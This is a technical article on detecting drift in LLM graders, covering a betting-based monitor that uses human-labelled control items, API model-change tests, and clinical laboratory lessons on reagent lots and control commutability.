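Suppose an update raises a grader's scores by 0.07, which the gap formula halves to 0.035. Assume the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 100.

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* gives the fastest average rate at which a bettor's wealth can grow. When the mean of a bell curve shifts, the natural logarithm of wealth grows by at most shift² / (2 × SD²) per bet on average. Here that is 0.035² / (2 × 0.1²), or 0.061, so wealth grows by about 6% per control scoring. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the ideal bettor needs about 4.6 / 0.061, or 75, control scorings to multiply its wealth by 100. At one control for every five live responses, the product handles about 375 responses before the alarm.

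Li's bettors are slower than this because they have to learn the right stake as they go and cannot always use it. The ideal stake in this example is 0.035 / 0.1², or 3.5, but at that size a single unlucky score could push the wealth below zero. To prevent this, the stake is capped at about 2 when the baseline is near 0.5, which raises the requirement to a little over 90 scorings, or about 470 responses.

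Small shifts take much longer to detect, because the number of scorings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. If the update raises scores by 0.035 instead of 0.07, even the ideal bettor needs about 300 control scorings, or 1,500 responses. Lowering the false alarm rate has a smaller effect. Cutting α from 10% to 1% raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000 but requires only 50% more scorings.

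### Choosing between the system and the grader

A harsher grader lowers both the live scores and the control scores, so both tests may raise an alarm. Li compares when the alarms occur to decide whether the grader or the system changed.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither test | No change |
| Control test only | Grader |
| Main test only | System |
| Both, with the control alarm first or at most W responses after the main alarm | Grader |
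| Both, with the control alarm more than W responses after the main alarm | System |

W is a waiting period that Li calls the guard window. If the grader becomes harsher and the main test raises its alarm first, the monitor wrongly attributes the change to the system when the control test does not follow within that period. In one run, the grader changed after 300 responses. The control test raised its alarm at response 735 and the main test at 1,098, so the monitor correctly attributed the change to the grader.

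A team can make the control test more likely to detect a changed grader in time by scoring control items more often or by making W longer. A longer W does not increase the risk of wrongly blaming the grader, because the limit on false alarms in the control test holds however long the test runs. But it does delay blaming the system, because after an alarm from the main test alone, the team must first wait for W more responses.

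If the system and the grader change together, the monitor is designed to report a grader change, because the main test depends on the grader's scores and its alarm means little until the team has dealt with the grader. A real fault in the system could go unrepaired in the meantime.

### Results on two datasets

Li used two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains AI assistants' responses rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Each run was a stream of 1,200 responses with the change at response 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The settings were the same for both datasets.

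The runs were simulations. The graders scored each item once under each condition, and the simulations replayed these scores in different orders. They therefore leave out the variation in a grader's repeated scores of the same response, and any change a provider introduces gradually.

The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li describes this as a silent version update, although the new model is also smaller. The new grader raised average scores slightly, by up to 0.07. The chance of detecting the change depended heavily on the controls.

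| Control items | Scoring rate | Control scorings after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | About 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The number of control items and the scoring rate rose together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The worked example suggests that the rate mattered most. With one control in 20, the grader scored controls only 45 times after the change, but an ideal bettor would need 75 scorings to detect a shift of 0.07. With 200 controls, the median delay on HelpSteer2 was 498 responses, close to the estimate of 470, though that estimate depends on an assumed SD.

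The second change kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader but made its prompt stricter, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics, and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the TL;DR rubrics. In half the runs, the system became worse at the same time. The table shows how many of the 120 runs on each dataset ended with the verdict "grader".

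| Waiting period W | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 91 | 115 |
| 150 responses | 102 | 119 |
| 300 responses | 110 | 120 |

In all the other runs, the monitor attributed the change to the system. It did better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered those scores more and the control test reacted sooner. The median delay was 205 responses on TL;DR and 370 on HelpSteer2.

With too few control scorings, the monitor can mistake a changed grader for a changed system, which can be worse than missing the change. In another set of runs, Li artificially lowered the grader's scores by 0.25 and used only 50 controls, scored at a rate of 1 in 20, with a waiting period of 50 responses. The monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. A team acting on this result would have rolled back a healthy product in many of these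 runs. With 200 controls scored at a rate of 1 in 5, the number of wrong attributions fell to 0 on HelpSteer2 and 6 on TL;DR.

When nothing had changed, the monitor wrongly reported a change in the grader in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, within the 10% limit. It was less reliable at its original task of detecting a decline in the system. When only the system became worse, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

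### Comparison with older tests

Li also ran two older tests on the same control scores. After every new control scoring, a rolling z-test compares the recent average gap with the baseline and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the baseline, like a CUSUM chart. Its threshold came from 60 extra streams in which nothing changed, and the betting test does not need such streams.

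| Test | False alarms on unchanged streams | New model detected | Strict prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2* | | | |
| Betting test | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| *TL;DR* | | | |
| Betting test | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% |

The betting test's 97% for the new model on HelpSteer2 is lower than the 60 of 60 reported earlier, apparently because this comparison excludes alarms raised before the change. The z-test raised such early alarms in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR.

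The z-test is a weak baseline. Li calls it the industry standard without citing a survey, and its 5% limit is not designed for repeated checks. The Page–Hinkley result is more informative because that test kept false alarms low but still missed most of the model changes. The comparison does not include a control chart with Westgard's rules.

The full monitor costs about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every response. The control scorings account for 20 of those percentage points, and the main test accounts for most of the rest. A cheaper version costs 21% but misses most declines in the system. At the price Li uses, $0.00156 per call, the 240 control scorings in a run cost about 37 cents. The human labels for the control items probably cost far more.

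### What the monitor can miss

The monitor never flagged the system when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original grader, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The new grader gave higher scores, and the main test detects only drops in scores, so, as Li acknowledges, the replacement could hardly have triggered it. The strict prompt is the fairer test of whether the monitor can distinguish a changed grader from a changed system. However, the experiment used only one such prompt, written by the monitor's designer, and every grader was a Gemini model.

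The control test also tracks only averages. On HelpSteer2's correctness rubric, the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the average score by just 0.008, yet the two models gave the same score to only 70% of the responses. A team using this rubric alone would have had almost no chance of an alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns more generally that a new grader can also change the ranking of items or lose the ability to tell them apart.

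A grader change that affects only one topic is also hard to detect, because the control test pools topics to reduce the number of control items needed. If a grader changes only on coding questions, and these make up a sixth of the controls, the average shift is a sixth as large and takes about 36 times as many scorings to detect. The main test checks each topic separately, because a version that pooled them never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

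A long stable period may also delay detection. In Li's test, the bettors' stakes depend on past gaps, and every run had only about 60 gaps before the change. If the average includes every gap since monitoring began, a year of stable scores would keep the stakes low for some time after a change. Restarting the test each month would avoid this, but every restart adds a new risk of a false alarm. A limit of 10% per month would allow up to a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, while a limit of 1% would allow up to about 11%.

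Frozen human scores can also go out of date. If a company decides that its assistant should give shorter answers and updates the grader's instructions to match, the control test will correctly report a changed grader, but the old human scores will be the wrong standard. Li recommends having people rescore the control items from time to time.

The live responses can also change while the grader stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can lose agreement with people when users behave differently or new kinds of cases appear. Frozen controls cannot reveal this because the grader itself has not drifted, but fresh human labels can. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people score about 300 new items every week, with extra weight on recent additions to the catalogue. During a large online trial,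 the grader passed every weekly check, but the reviewers found recurring faults that the agreement figures had not shown.

### Testing whether the model behind an API has changed

Control items measure a change through its effect on scores. A team can also test directly, without human labels, whether an API still serves the same model. The provider's documentation is not enough to establish this. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only five documented a way to request a fixed version, and none gave outsiders a way to verify which model had answered. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases.

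The most sensitive method uses token probabilities. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the probabilities of the top candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these probabilities. The values vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the test compares averages from two periods. It then shuffles the readings between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

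In experiments on open models, this method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The method found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). Of four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The main obstacle is access, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned probabilities.

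Other tests compare only the returned text. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of responses, one from a trusted reference and one from the API. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models.

These comparisons are now much cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick a letter, a number or a colour, or to make a similarly simple choice. Models consistently pick some answers more often than others. Suppose a model picked the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 earlier replies but now picks it in only 15 of 50. If nothing had changed, the expected count would be 30 with an SD of about 3.5, so 15 is more than 4 SD below it. The full method asks five questions 50 times each and combines the results.

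The test was evaluated on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by substituting each model for every other. In a closer study of four of these models, it reached the right conclusion more than 99.5% of the time for each. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The test is meant to catch resellers who secretly supply a cheaper model, but a team could also use it to compare an API's current replies with its earlier ones.

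Another way to save money is to use prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, so most prompts give the same answer before and after a small change to the model. With a near-tie, even a tiny change can alter the answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. Later checks use five of these prompts, again three times each. In experiments with open models, the method performed about as well as the best earlier text-only test at roughly one-thirtieth of the cost.

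The same study monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public announcement by the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. A switch like this, if unannounced, would be a serious problem for a team using the endpoint as a grader.

Many real changes matter much less. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares replies to a fixed set of prompts every few hours and accumulates the evidence with a betting method, as Li does. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model, a compressed model and new serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. When it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company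 confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it does not show that a grader running on Parasail would have given different scores.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) found that the gap between two levels of reasoning effort varied from one date to another, even though the settings were identical. An auditor who compares a reseller's replies with stored ones could therefore mistake a change at the original provider for fraud by the reseller. A team monitoring a grader doesn't need to distinguish between the two, since either one may affect the grader's scores.

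Direct tests miss some changes too. Miao and colleagues switch reasoning off where they can, but many graders reason before giving a verdict. A provider could reduce the amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, without changing how the model picks a number or a colour. Direct tests also use their own short prompts, so they cannot detect an edit to the grader's prompt or a fault in its parser.

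The cheapest arrangement is probably to run a direct test every hour and rescore the control items whenever it raises an alarm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend their method as a frequent check that triggers a closer investigation. Hourly checks might also catch short faults like the one in GPT-5.6 Terra. The team still needs to rescore the control items on a regular schedule, because the direct test would not detect the team's own prompt edits.

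## A creatinine reagent that shifted patients' results but not the controls

Control charts and Li's monitor both rely on the assumption that a change affecting the grader's live scores will also affect its scores on the control items. Clinical laboratories assume the same about their control samples, and sometimes they are wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a case at their hospital in Nanjing, China, in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*. It involved creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors read a high level as a sign of kidney trouble.

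On November 16, 2017, laboratory staff noticed that several patients' creatinine results did not fit their symptoms or their earlier results. That day's controls had passed four of the Westgard rules (1-3s, 2-2s, R-4s and 4-1s). The staff reviewed the day's work and found that a new reagent lot had gone into use by accident and that a technician had skipped the usual check on it. The old lot had worked well for more than three months.

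The team then measured 20 patient samples and both controls with each lot. The table shows the results for the controls and six of the patients, in micromoles per litre.

| Sample | Old lot | New lot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low control | 135.0 | 134.6 | −0.3% |
| High control | 449.5 | 445.0 | −1.0% |
| Patient 1 | 43.5 | 94.8 | +117.9% |
| Patient 4 | 66.6 | 145.1 | +117.9% |
| Patient 10 | 132.1 | 237.3 | +79.6% |
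| Patient 11 | 134.3 | 142.0 | +5.7% |
| Patient 15 | 428.3 | 439.3 | +2.6% |
| Patient 20 | 887.9 | 892.1 | +0.5% |

The 20 patients' results rose by 34% on average, and ten changed by more than the 12% that the Chinese standard allows. The error was largest at low concentrations. All six samples below 80 rose by at least 30%, while none of the six above 400 changed by more than 7%.

Part of the problem was that neither control covered the range where most patients were. Even the low control, at 135, was about twice the typical patient's result of 66. But concentration does not fully explain the shift, because patients 10 and 11 both had initial results close to the low control, and one result rose by 80% while the other rose by 6%. Something in the samples other than creatinine probably affected the reaction.

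The reagent comes as two liquids, so the team paired old and new lots to find the faulty one. With the new Reagent 1 and the old Reagent 2, patient 1's result was 98.4. With the old Reagent 1 and the new Reagent 2, it was 46.2, close to the original 43.5. The new lot of Reagent 1 was therefore at fault, though the team did not establish what was wrong with it. The controls stayed within their limits in every combination.

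The shift was much clearer in the patients' results. The 360 patients measured with the new lot that day had a median of 102, while the daily median over the previous month had stayed between 61 and 70. The staff found the fault before any of the 360 reports went out and reran every sample with the old reagent.

The check that the technician skipped would probably have caught the shift. The laboratory normally measures five patient samples with both lots and accepts the new lot if at least four agree within the limit. With five samples drawn at random from these 20, it would have rejected the new lot about 85% of the time, but it would have accepted the lot if all five had concentrations above 400.

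### Why controls and patient samples can disagree

A control material is commutable if it responds to a change in the method the same way real patient samples do. The Nanjing controls were not commutable between the two lots.

The difference usually comes from the matrix, which is everything in a sample apart from the substance being measured. Fresh serum changes too quickly to serve as a control, so laboratories need material that stays the same for months. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* describes how manufacturers make stable materials for comparing laboratories. They pool patient samples, add more of the substance, stabilise the mixture and sometimes freeze-dry it. This processing can alter a protein's structure, and additives such as anticoagulants can interfere with the test. A reagent may then react differently with the control than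 with fresh serum.

Another risk is that the supplier may have optimised the controls that come with its reagents to give the right answer with each new lot, as Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences*. That cannot explain the Nanjing case, because the controls there came from a different company.

To test commutability, a laboratory measures a set of patient samples with two methods and plots one result against the other. It fits a line through the points and draws a band around the line that should contain 95% of patient samples. Then it measures the control with both methods. If the control falls inside the band, its two results are related in the same way as those of the patient samples.

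*Different Analytical Modes on Automatic Hematology Analyzers for Testing Quality Control Materials* applied this test to white blood cell counts on two analysers. One company's high control read 15.77 billion cells per litre on the first analyser. A patient sample with that count should read between 15.70 and 16.31 on the second, but the control read 16.77 and failed. The same company's medium control read 7.72 on the first analyser and 7.76 on the second, within the expected range of 7.49 to 8.08.

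Whether a material is commutable can depend on which methods are being compared. In *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, three commercial controls were commutable on three, two and four of five portable glucose meters, respectively, while whole blood prepared by the researchers was commutable on all five. For troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* reports that only pooled human serum was commutable, and that errors for the other materials ranged from −83% to 944%.

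*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* points out a weakness in the test. The band is wide when a method has a lot of random error, so a bad control can pass, and it may be so narrow for a very precise method that a good control fails.

### How common the problem is

The largest of three studies, *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (Miller, Erek and colleagues, 2011), examined records of 661 lot changes covering 82 substances. Many changes involved more than one control, which gave 1,483 comparisons. In 40.9% of them, the change in the control differed significantly from the change in the patient samples.

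A steady control was weak evidence that patients' results were also steady. In 83% of the comparisons, the control moved by less than 1 SD, so a chart would probably have shown nothing unusual. Yet in 37.7% of these comparisons, the change in the control did not match the change in patients' results. When the control moved by 1 SD or more, the figure was 57.0%, so a shifted control was also poor evidence that patients' results had shifted by the same amount.

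Other estimates are lower. Ambade, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, found significant differences in 10 of 60 lot changes (16.7%) at a laboratory in Pune, India. They cite an earlier study by Cho and colleagues that found such differences in 7.8% of 360 changes. The Pune figure may be too low because the laboratory compared only two control results with ten patient results each time. With so few results, its statistical test can reach significance only if both controls changed more than all ten patient samples, or both changed less than all ten.

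A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to affect treatment, so none of these percentages is a rate of dangerous errors. Almost none of the Pune lots changed results by more than the laboratory's acceptable limits.

### Checking a new lot on patient samples

The obvious remedy is to test each new lot on real patient samples. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes guidelines for laboratories, has a procedure for this called EP26. *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) divides it into two stages.

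The laboratory does the first stage once per test. It chooses a critical difference, the smallest change between lots that would be medically unacceptable, and decides which concentrations matter most to doctors. It uses these and the test's random error to look up the number of patient samples needed and a rejection limit, which is lower than the critical difference. In the second stage, which is quick and repeated for each new lot, staff measure the samples with the old and new lots and reject the new lot if the average difference exceeds the limit.

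Suppose a test has an SD of 2% and a critical difference of 6%. In a worked example with these proportions, the guideline sets the rejection limit at 60% of the critical difference, or 3.6%, and requires only three samples. Each difference between lots contains the random error of two measurements, so the average of three differences has an SD of 2% × √2 / √3, or 1.6%. If the new lot really reads 6% too high, the average difference will exceed 3.6% about 93% of the time.

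In CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide*, the laboratory compares patient samples first and controls second. If the patient results agree between the old and new lots but the control results have shifted, the laboratory keeps the new lot and gives the controls new target values.

The samples' concentrations can matter as much as their number. Tao and colleagues worked out EP26 plans for 16 tests, each of which needed 3 to 12 samples. In the laboratory's checks from 2019, only 62 of 245 measurements were near a concentration at which doctors make decisions. The new plans and the old five-sample rule agreed in all 32 comparisons, but every lot passed, so the comparisons don't show which method would be better at catching a bad lot.

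To save effort, some laboratories test patient samples only when they expect trouble. Füzéry's *Managing Reagent Lot to Lot Variability* describes a 2006 scheme that sorts tests by their history. The laboratory runs ten patient samples every time for tests that have differed widely between lots, but runs them for stable tests only if the controls shift. If the Nanjing laboratory had classed creatinine as stable, this scheme would have missed the bad lot.

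### Small changes that add up

EP26's weak point is its small number of samples. In the invented example, a lot that gives results 2% higher than the previous lot has an 84% chance of passing. Three such lots in a row have a 59% chance of all passing, which would leave patients' results 6% too high. Each comparison uses the previous lot as its standard, so the check cannot detect the cumulative increase.

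Something like this happened with a test for insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a hormone that doctors measure when they suspect a patient has too much growth hormone. Over two or three years, doctors contacted the Mayo Clinic's laboratory more and more often about high results in patients with no signs of that condition. As Füzéry recounts, Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues (2013) reviewed five years of lot comparisons. Every new lot had passed, yet the share of patients above the normal range had grown and the share below it had shrunk.

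The University of Virginia had similar problems with the same test. *Could your laboratory catch this error?* (Westgard, 2013) reports the Mayo Clinic's estimate that a laboratory testing 1,000 patients a month might produce about 50 false positives. The researchers calculated that they would have needed hundreds of patient samples per comparison to detect the problem, which is impractical even for a large laboratory. According to ADLM, an American association for laboratory medicine, laboratories use as few as three or four samples or as many as 20 to 40. A moving average of patients' results might have revealed the drift without extra samples.

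### Control items that do not resemble live responses

A grader's control items can also differ from live responses in ways that matter. Teams often collect control items when they first build a grader, so the items came from an older version of the graded system. They may be short, because short responses are easier to label. If the team dropped items that the labellers disagreed on, only clear-cut cases remain, and a changed grader is least likely to change its verdict on those.

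Suppose an update lowers a grader's scores for long answers. If every control item is under 200 words and half the live answers are over 500, live scores will fall while the control chart stays flat. Li's monitor could then report the grader's change as a change in the system.

If a team takes its controls from a published benchmark, a new grader may have been trained on the items and their labels. It could then score them correctly from memory and do worse on everything else. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which measured version changes on 48 control items, separately tested whether graders recognized the items.

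Old control items can also mislead when the grader has not changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (by Jiapeng Li, 2026, not the Yitao Li who designed the monitor) studied graders that decide whether a coding agent has fixed a software fault. The main experiment used 35 agents on 250 tasks, with software tests providing the correct answers. The graders accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable. Eight more agent configurations showed the same pattern on the same tasks. Control items from an older agent would not reveal these extra mistakes.

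Using the old items to correct the new scores can increase the error. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of the old agent's correct fixes and 30% of its failed ones. The standard correction subtracts 0.30 from the acceptance rate and divides by 0.50, the difference between the two rates. If the old agent succeeds half the time, the grader accepts 55% of its fixes, and the correction correctly gives 50%. Now suppose the new agent also succeeds half the time, and the grader still accepts 80% of its correct fixes but accepts 40% of its failed ones. The acceptance rate rises to 60%, and the correction gives a success rate of 60%. The raw scores show a false improvement of 5 points, and the correction doubles it to 10.

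In the experiment, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase may be noise, because the division also magnifies sampling error in the old figures. Jiapeng Li recommends instead that people or tests check a sample of current outputs from both versions.

### Comparing the two shifts

When a team plans to change its grader, it could test its control items much as a laboratory tests a control material, using the following steps.

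1. Draw a random sample of recent live responses that covers every important topic and length.
2. Score the sample and the control items with both grader versions, keeping everything else the same.
3. Run the old version a second time to see how many verdicts change by chance.
4. Calculate how far the pass rate moved on the live responses and on the control items, and compare the two shifts.
5. Ask people to label the live responses whose verdicts changed.

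Here is an invented result.

| | 200 control items | 200 live responses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from pass to fail | 5 | 20 |
| Changed from fail to pass | 5 | 4 |
| Change in pass rate | 0 points | −8 points |
| SD of that change | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |

The two shifts differ by 8 points, which is about 2.8 times the SD of the difference (√(1.6² + 2.4²), or 2.9 points). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 200 comparisons. These control items are not commutable for this change, and a chart based on them would have missed it.

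If both shifts had been −8 points, the control items would have passed the test for this update, though the next update might affect them differently. If only the control items' scores had shifted, the team could follow CLSI's example by keeping the new grader and resetting the baseline.

The comparison needs human labels only at the last step, and only for the 24 changed verdicts. Where the two versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't show which version is more accurate on the live sample. If people agree with the new grader on most of the 24, the shift is an improvement, but scores from before and after the update are still not comparable.

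The three samples used in the EP26 example would be far too few here. Suppose the team wants to detect a 3-point shift in the live pass rate with the same 93% power, and again sets the rejection limit at 60% of the critical difference. If 12% of verdicts change, as in the table, the team needs about 1,800 live responses. A laboratory couldn't spare that many blood samples, but scoring 1,800 responses with both versions would cost less than $6 at the price in Yitao Li's experiment. For the same precision on each topic, the team would need about 1,800 responses per topic.

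An unannounced update is harder to check because the old version may already be gone. But stored text doesn't degrade as blood does, so a grader team can save each day's live responses with their scores and rescore a sample the next day. The Nanjing team had to test its samples within four hours of collection. Yesterday's responses closely resemble today's, so rescoring them largely avoids the problem of commutability. This check would miss slow drift for the same reason that the IGF-1 comparisons did, so the grader team should also rescore some responses from several months earlier.

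For scores on a scale, a team could copy the laboratory's plot, with the old grader's score on one axis and the new grader's on the other. The weakness of the 95% band would then matter a great deal, because a grader that often moves a response by a point or two on a 10-point scale would have a band wide enough to accept almost any control item. It is safer to compare the average shifts and base the limit on how large a difference would affect a decision.

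### Replacing control items without losing the record

Control items need replacing as the product changes, but results on a new set can't be compared directly with earlier points on the chart. If the grader agrees with the human labels on 95% of the old items and 91% of the new ones, the new items may be harder and the grader unchanged.

Laboratories face the same problem whenever a batch of control material runs out. Pooling results from different batches can hide the problem by making the control limits too wide. In Tao and colleagues' laboratory, the scatter of a vitamin B12 control was between 3.3% and 5.0% within single batches but 5.6% across all batches combined. A grader team should likewise calculate a separate mean and SD for each set of control items.

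To connect the two records, the team can have the grader score both sets every day for 20 days before retiring the old one. If agreement on the old set has slipped from 95% to 94% by then, and agreement on the new set averages 91%, using 91% as the baseline would treat the slightly drifted grader as normal. The team should record that the new chart starts one point below the original standard. This assumes that the earlier drift would have affected both sets equally. If agreement on either set changes suddenly during the overlap, the team needs to find the cause and start the 20 days again.

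Each connection adds uncertainty. With the SD of 1.1 points from the earlier example, a 20-day average has an SD of about 0.25 points, and the difference between two such averages has an SD of 0.35. After four replacements, the accumulated SD is about 0.7 points, enough to obscure a small drift.

Replacing part of the set at a time makes the change more gradual. A team with 200 items could swap 50 every three months, so that each item is used for a year and consecutive periods share 150 items. It could also keep another 50 items permanently, so that it can always compare the current grader with the original. Results from a set that small are noisy, with an SD of about 2.2 points per run, but averaging 20 runs reduces that to 0.5. The permanent items will gradually resemble live responses less, so they can supplement the newer items but not replace them.

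Routine reviews may already provide fresh items with human labels. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, the weekly sample includes explanations that the grader approved at once, approved after revision and rejected. Some of these could become control items once people have labelled them. Because the sample over-represents new catalogue entries, a team would have to reweight it to match live traffic. The team should also keep the items unpublished, so that later graders are less likely to be trained on them.

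## Replacing one grader version with the next

Most checks described so far test for a change in a grader's average score or agreement. A new model version can also rank responses differently, or stop distinguishing between them, and each problem needs a different remedy. Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang separated these problems in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, published in October 2026. They preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before seeing the scores.

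The study also tested the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. An earlier audit by Zongyou Yang and colleagues had already cast doubt on whether they are more accurate. In 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, accuracy improved significantly in only two, and both involved moving up from a very small Qwen3 model.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang write a grader's score as

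score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the grader's assessment of an item on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed amount added to every total, and g converts the total into the reported score. A new version can change any of b, w and g.

In the invented example below, the old grader gives soundness and novelty equal weight.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
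|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

When the origin moves, b rises by 1, so every score goes up by a point and the order stays the same. In the "changed order" column, novelty counts three times as much as soundness, and C overtakes A. The average only drops from 5.5 to 5.25, so someone looking at a chart of averages could easily miss the change. In the last column, g is almost flat and every total is 7. The grader's written comments may still differ between proposals, but its scores no longer distinguish them.

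### Three upgrades on the same proposals

The study used 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026 that had human reviews. Of these, 48 were control items (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The other 300 stood in for live work, though many comparisons used only 220 of them.

The graders were successive versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so Zhang and Yang could be sure that the weights didn't change during the study. Gemma's new version was slightly larger than the old one, while Qwen and Mistral stayed the same size.

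| Upgrade | Shift on controls | Shift on pool | Rank correlation | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The SD here measures how much scores differ between proposals, rather than the scatter of repeated results as on a control chart. For Qwen, 0.33 SD is roughly half a point. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, compares the order of every pair of proposals under the two versions. It is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse as keep it. The last column gives the share of the highest-scoring 30% of proposals that dropped out of that group.

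Qwen's change between versions came closest to a constant shift in scores. The shift was about the same on the controls and the pool, and the newer version was more lenient on weak, average and strong proposals. Newer graders are therefore not always harsher.

Gemma's average shift across the whole pool was too small to distinguish from zero because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

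Many of Gemma's changes were probably improvements. The old version had scored flawed proposals too generously, and the new version's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other graders in the study. A changed ranking can therefore be a good reason to adopt a new grader.

The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score. Someone looking only at the average would have seen a somewhat more lenient grader. The parser read every reply, and the grader wrote a specific justification for each proposal, with very little shared wording. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed controls than in the sound ones, which the old version had not done. The fault was in the last step, where the grader turned its assessment into a number.

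That fault depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the SD of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 pieces of code, the new Mistral spread its scores normally and separated correct code from faulty code nearly as well as the old version. A team therefore can't rely on a test of the same upgrade that someone else ran on a different task.

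Some of the turnover in the top 30% is ordinary scatter. When Zhang and Yang ran the old Mistral twice on the pool, 38% of its top 30% changed with no upgrade at all. They compared the turnover between versions with the average turnover between two runs of the same version. The upgrade added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. (The total turnover in this comparison differs from the table's, so the two sets of figures can't be subtracted.)

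### Whether the new version simply knows more

A newer model might score a proposal differently because it has more knowledge of the subject, or because the paper was in its training data. When tested, the new Qwen identified the titles of 29% of the proposals, and the old one 12%.

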